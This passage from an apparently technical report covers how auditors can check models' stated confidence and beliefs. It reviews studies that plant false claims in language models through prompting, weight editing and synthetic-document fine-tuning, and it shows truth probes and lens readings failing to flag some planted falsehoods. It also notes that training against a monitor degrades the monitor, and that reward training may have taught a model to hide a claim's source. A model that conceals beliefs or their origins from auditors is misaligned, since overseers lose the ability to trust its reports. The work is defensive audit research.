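| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

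The confidence numbers the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote "100" on essentially every sample. In one pair of answers about the secret word "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence to both the right answer and a wrong one, while agreement across samples gave them 75% and 10%. Reading the probabilities of five fixed labels worked better. "Very high" was almost always the most likely label, but the probabilities still carried information, as Qwen's attached confidence did in Ferrara's study when its main answer hardly changed.

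Scoring the candidate words also made the oracles more accurate. When they generated text freely, they often answered with generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word. On these samples, scoring the candidates found the right word in a third to a half of cases. When the auditor can't list the candidates, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling agreement, which they could tune with only five known secret words. They note that the hardest case, with no candidates and no labelled examples, is also the most important for finding a hidden objective, and they suggest using the scores there mainly to decide which answers to check first.

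The auditor's instrument therefore needs its own reliability marker, and someone has to test that marker on cases with known answers. Good results on secret words don't establish that an oracle can read how reliable a stored belief is, so an auditor would need to repeat the calibration test for that task.

Developers attach introspection adapters to the model under audit so that it can describe what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues (2026, cited in Ferrara) used them to have models report behaviours that researchers had implanted. An adapter produces a readable account without a separate oracle, but it also changes the model, so the reports may reflect what the adapter learned in training. An auditor should therefore test the adapter on new kinds of implanted behaviour and on models with no implanted behaviour.

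Training a model against a monitor can degrade the monitor.

### What each level of access can establish

Each row below adds one kind of access, except the comparison with an outside model, which an auditor can run with or without activations.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How often checkable claims at each stated confidence are true | Whether the number comes from the model's own knowledge or from a rule about the question |
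| Token probabilities as well | Whether a graded signal remains when the written answer or number hardly varies | What internal state produces the signal |
| Reading activations | Whether the activations contain information about correctness that the report leaves out | Whether the model uses that information |
| Altering activations | Whether the report follows a particular internal state | Whether the state tracks correctness, and whether the model represents it as its own |
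| An outside model with the same inputs | Whether someone without access to the model's state can predict the report equally well | Whether shared successes and failures hide private information |

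## Testing the audit on planted facts

An auditor who reads beliefs from a model's activations needs to know how often those readings are wrong. To find out, researchers train a false claim into a model. They know the claim is false and where the model learned it, so they can check whether the auditor's method distinguishes it from what the model learned in ordinary training.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to obvious nonsense. In most experiments, they planted one claim at a time in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. For one claim, they described professional bakers baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and gave reasons and consequences.

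### Ways to plant a claim

The team compared three methods.

- **Prompting** leaves the weights alone. Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for Llama to read before each conversation, and the team kept the most effective set.
- **Direct editing** changes the weights where the model seems to store a fact, for example so that "the capital of France" leads to "Rome". The team used a method called AlphaEdit and had to break each description into single-sentence edits.
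- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** trains the model on 40,000 documents that another model has written, such as news articles and textbook passages, all consistent with the claim. The team mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a fixed tag in front of each synthetic document, which the model read but didn't learn to predict. Without these two measures, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

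### Belief depth

Training a model on a claim doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that researchers have to check a planted belief in essentially the same way as any other, and that the model might only be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, the degree to which a planted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. Its three parts are generality, robustness and internal representation.

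Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't ask about it. The team had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate maintenance budgets for bakeries. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, though less so with the most absurd claims. Direct editing mostly failed, and often planted only one consequence of a claim.

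Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. The team told the model that someone had just trained it on something false, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Models often abandoned prompted beliefs. One prompted model stated that Kansas voters had removed abortion protections in 2022, but when asked what was false in that answer, it correctly replied that they had rejected the amendment that would have removed them. Beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived, except for the most absurd ones. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In tests on Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

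A model can also pass one of these tests and fail another. The model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. If that is right, an auditor should report which tests the model passed for each claim instead of a single verdict of "believed".

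The team put a warning at the top of every synthetic document saying the document was meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened belief only in the most absurd claims, although the model could identify it when asked. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made no clear difference either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models, by contrast, had first learned from training questions which tag to distrust.

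### Which planted falsehoods passed the probes

To measure how the model represented planted claims internally, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They then applied it to each planted claim and the true claim it replaced. Planting counted as successful when the probe classified the planted claim as true and the original as false. The success rate was high for most claims planted by prompting or synthetic documents, again except for the most absurd ones.

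Models given the claim in a prompt often abandoned it under pressure, even though the probe classified it as true. Auditors therefore can't conclude from a probe reading in one context that the model will keep asserting the claim in another.

The team then built a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 unplanted facts in the test. They trained a linear probe to separate true from false statements about 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject. Unlike the ordinary probe, this one could learn from planted falsehoods with known labels. The table gives the results for claims planted with synthetic documents.

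| Type of false claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | A failed uprising against Assad in December 2024 | All passed as true |
| Event before the training data ends | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | 3 of 5 passed as true |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Detected |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Detected |

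The first row is less alarming than it looks, because the model had no earlier information about those events to contradict the planted version. A person who had read only false reports of an event would be in the same position. The second row is more troubling, because the training data contained evidence against those claims.

Slocum and colleagues describe the claims that passed as linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, which may be slightly too strong. In the test, a direction learned from the other 59 subjects didn't work on the remaining one. A direction specific to that claim might still exist, but an auditor couldn't find it without already knowing that the claim was false.

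### The control with planted true facts

The planted true facts are meant to keep the probe from scoring well by detecting something other than truth. If an auditor compares only planted falsehoods with facts from ordinary training, the two groups differ in writing style and in when the model learned them, as well as in truth, and models keep a readable trace of training order. A probe could score perfectly by detecting which claims the model recently learned from synthetic documents. If the training set also includes true claims planted in the same way, a probe that relies on this shortcut will misclassify them as false.

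When the team left out the planted true facts, the probe became better at detecting false claims about events before the end of the training data. Two of those five claims still passed to a substantial degree, as did all the claims about later events. So part of the improvement came from traces of the planting process. Those traces may help an auditor who only wants to find planted claims, but they don't help find false beliefs that a model picked up from ordinary text.

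Even with the control, the probe may have relied partly on style. The team broke down an adversarial probe's direction using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into features that people can often interpret. Some of the strongest features responded to false statements, conspiracy theories or hypothetical scenarios, as one would hope. Others responded to text about normal, conventional or cautious choices, which the probe treated as signs of truth. The synthetic documents used words related to surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the team suspects the probe learned to associate planted falsehoods with being surprising.

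This is evidence of a shortcut but not proof, because the team didn't report retesting the probe on documents rewritten without the surprised tone. The control wouldn't remove this shortcut if documents about false claims had a more surprised tone than those about true ones, which seems likely when the false claims are stranger.

The same habit helped auditors who could only ask questions. When the team asked models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted claim. These answers don't show that the models knew the claim was false. Without the tag and the web pages, models mentioned the planted subject about equally often whether the team asked what false information or what true information they had recently learned, because the subject was prominent.

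### Beliefs set by a prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires new training for every set of claims, so large tests take a lot of compute. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim between special tags in its prompt. They generated 10,280 false claims with matching true versions, then trained Qwen3-8B on documents, each preceded by the relevant claim in tags. They also included some true claims in the tags so that the tags wouldn't signal falsehood.

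The test used claims the model hadn't trained on. The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the claim without attributing it to the prompt in either the answer or the model's reasoning. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On claims from two public datasets, it reached only about 0.6 after training on 4,000 claims. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but mostly by openly following the prompt. It acted on them without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

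The team looked for hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates middle-layer activations into the words they would make the model more likely to write. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the lens's top ten words at each layer, just after the model had read the claim. The table gives the average counts.

| Model | False claim in the tags | True claim in the tags |
|---|---|---|
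| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| After training on tagged claims | 0.013 | 0.010 |

An auditor who relied on this lens reading would find no sign that the trained model regarded the false claims as false. But the model didn't hold them very firmly. When a user challenged it twice, it stood by the false claim in only 47% of conversations. The original model did so in 0.6%. The reading also didn't indicate which claims the trained model would keep. Its AUROC for separating claims the model never kept from claims it sometimes kept was 0.47, about the same as guessing.

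Training may also have made the count less sensitive to falsehoods. When the team placed false statements in the prompt without tags, the count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones. A low count could therefore mean that the model accepts a particular claim, or that it now flags falsehoods in prompts less often in general.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tags. This raised the belief rate further, and the model then stood by false claims in 55% of conversations. They caution that the reward was very similar to their measure of belief, so the model may have learned to hide its source without believing the claim any more deeply. An auditor should avoid scoring a model with a measure its developers used to train it.

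Planting a claim can also affect a model's unrelated beliefs. The team asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. The average was 34.3% across 25 models that had each trained on documents about one false claim, and 11.6% for the model trained on tagged claims. All of them were still about 95% confident that the matching real things were real. An auditor who tests a method on a model with planted claims is therefore using a model that is somewhat more likely than the original to accept invented things as real.

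### What a reliability marker would do

Neither study trained a reliability marker or measured stated confidence on planted claims, so the effect on markers is an inference, though a fairly direct one. Suppose a developer trains a model to state an internal probe's score, as Xi and colleagues did, and the model has thoroughly absorbed the claim about cakes. The ordinary truth probe classified most such claims as true and the original facts as false, so a marker based on a similar signal would probably give 450°F a high score and 350°F a low one.

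An auditor with access to activations might then find that the probe agrees with the stated number and that altering the activations changes that number, which confirms that the report comes from the internal state. But the claim is still false, and the agreement adds no evidence for it, because the marker and the audit both depend on the same mistaken belief. The objection that activations reflect recall and not truth is strongest in this case.

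The auditor can find such an error only by comparing the claim with something outside the model, such as a trusted document, a measurement, or another model with different training data. Internal signals should be more useful where a false claim conflicts with other things the model has learned, since the adversarial probes detected both the subtle and the obvious falsehoods.

### A test with matched controls

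A test of an audit method should include at least three groups of claims: planted falsehoods, planted truths, and truths the model already knew. The planted groups should match in subject, plausibility, length and number of documents. The simplest way to match style is to write one set of documents about a fact, such as the year a bridge opened, and change only the year. The team then trains one copy of the model on the true version and another on the false one. The team should remove words that express surprise from both versions, and should not train any probe on the claims used to test it.

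Before the audit, the team should run the generality and robustness tests on every planted claim. If the model never absorbed a falsehood, an auditor who reports that the model disbelieves it is right, but counting that report as detecting a false belief would inflate the score. The team should also test some invented names and ordinary falsehoods before and after planting, to see whether the training changed how the model handles unrelated claims.

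The main results are the shares of claims that the auditor flags as false in each group. Here are two hypothetical methods:

| Method | Planted falsehoods flagged | Planted truths flagged | Known truths flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 10% | 5% |

The middle column shows that method A mostly detects planting. A flags falsehoods only 10 percentage points more often than truths planted in the same way, while for method B the gap is 30 points. Without that column, A would look much better than B. Both methods miss many falsehoods, 20% for A and 60% for B, and a report should give these miss rates alongside the false alarm rates.

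The team should report results separately for claims that contradict what the model had already learned and claims about things it had learned nothing about. If the model has no other information about the bridge, and the two sets of documents differ only in the year, no method that examines only the model should be able to tell which year is true. A method that consistently can is probably picking up on a flaw in how the documents were matched. A good method could succeed only on the claims that contradict what the model had already learned.

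For a reliability marker, the team should also report the average mark in each group and the share of planted falsehoods marked above the threshold users would rely on. If planted truths and falsehoods get equally high marks, the marker measures how well the model absorbed a claim. Varying the number of documents would show how quickly the marks rise. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

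The sample size should be the number of claims, not the number of questions, because forty questions about one claim all test the same belief. If three of five claims pass, the rate is 60%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 23% to 88%. Narrowing it to roughly 10 points either side takes about 100 claims per group. Slocum and colleagues spent about \$80 per claim on generating documents, so documents for 100 false and 100 true claims would cost around \$16,000, or \$3,200 with the cheaper model they priced, not including training.

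Somebody should also check the labels. The published list of false claims about later events includes the June 2025 attacks on the Minnesota lawmakers Melissa Hortman and John Hoffman, which happened. The team made these claims by denying true events, so the list may show the original event instead of the denial used in the test. But if a true claim was planted as a falsehood, the test would have counted a probe's correct classification of it as an error.
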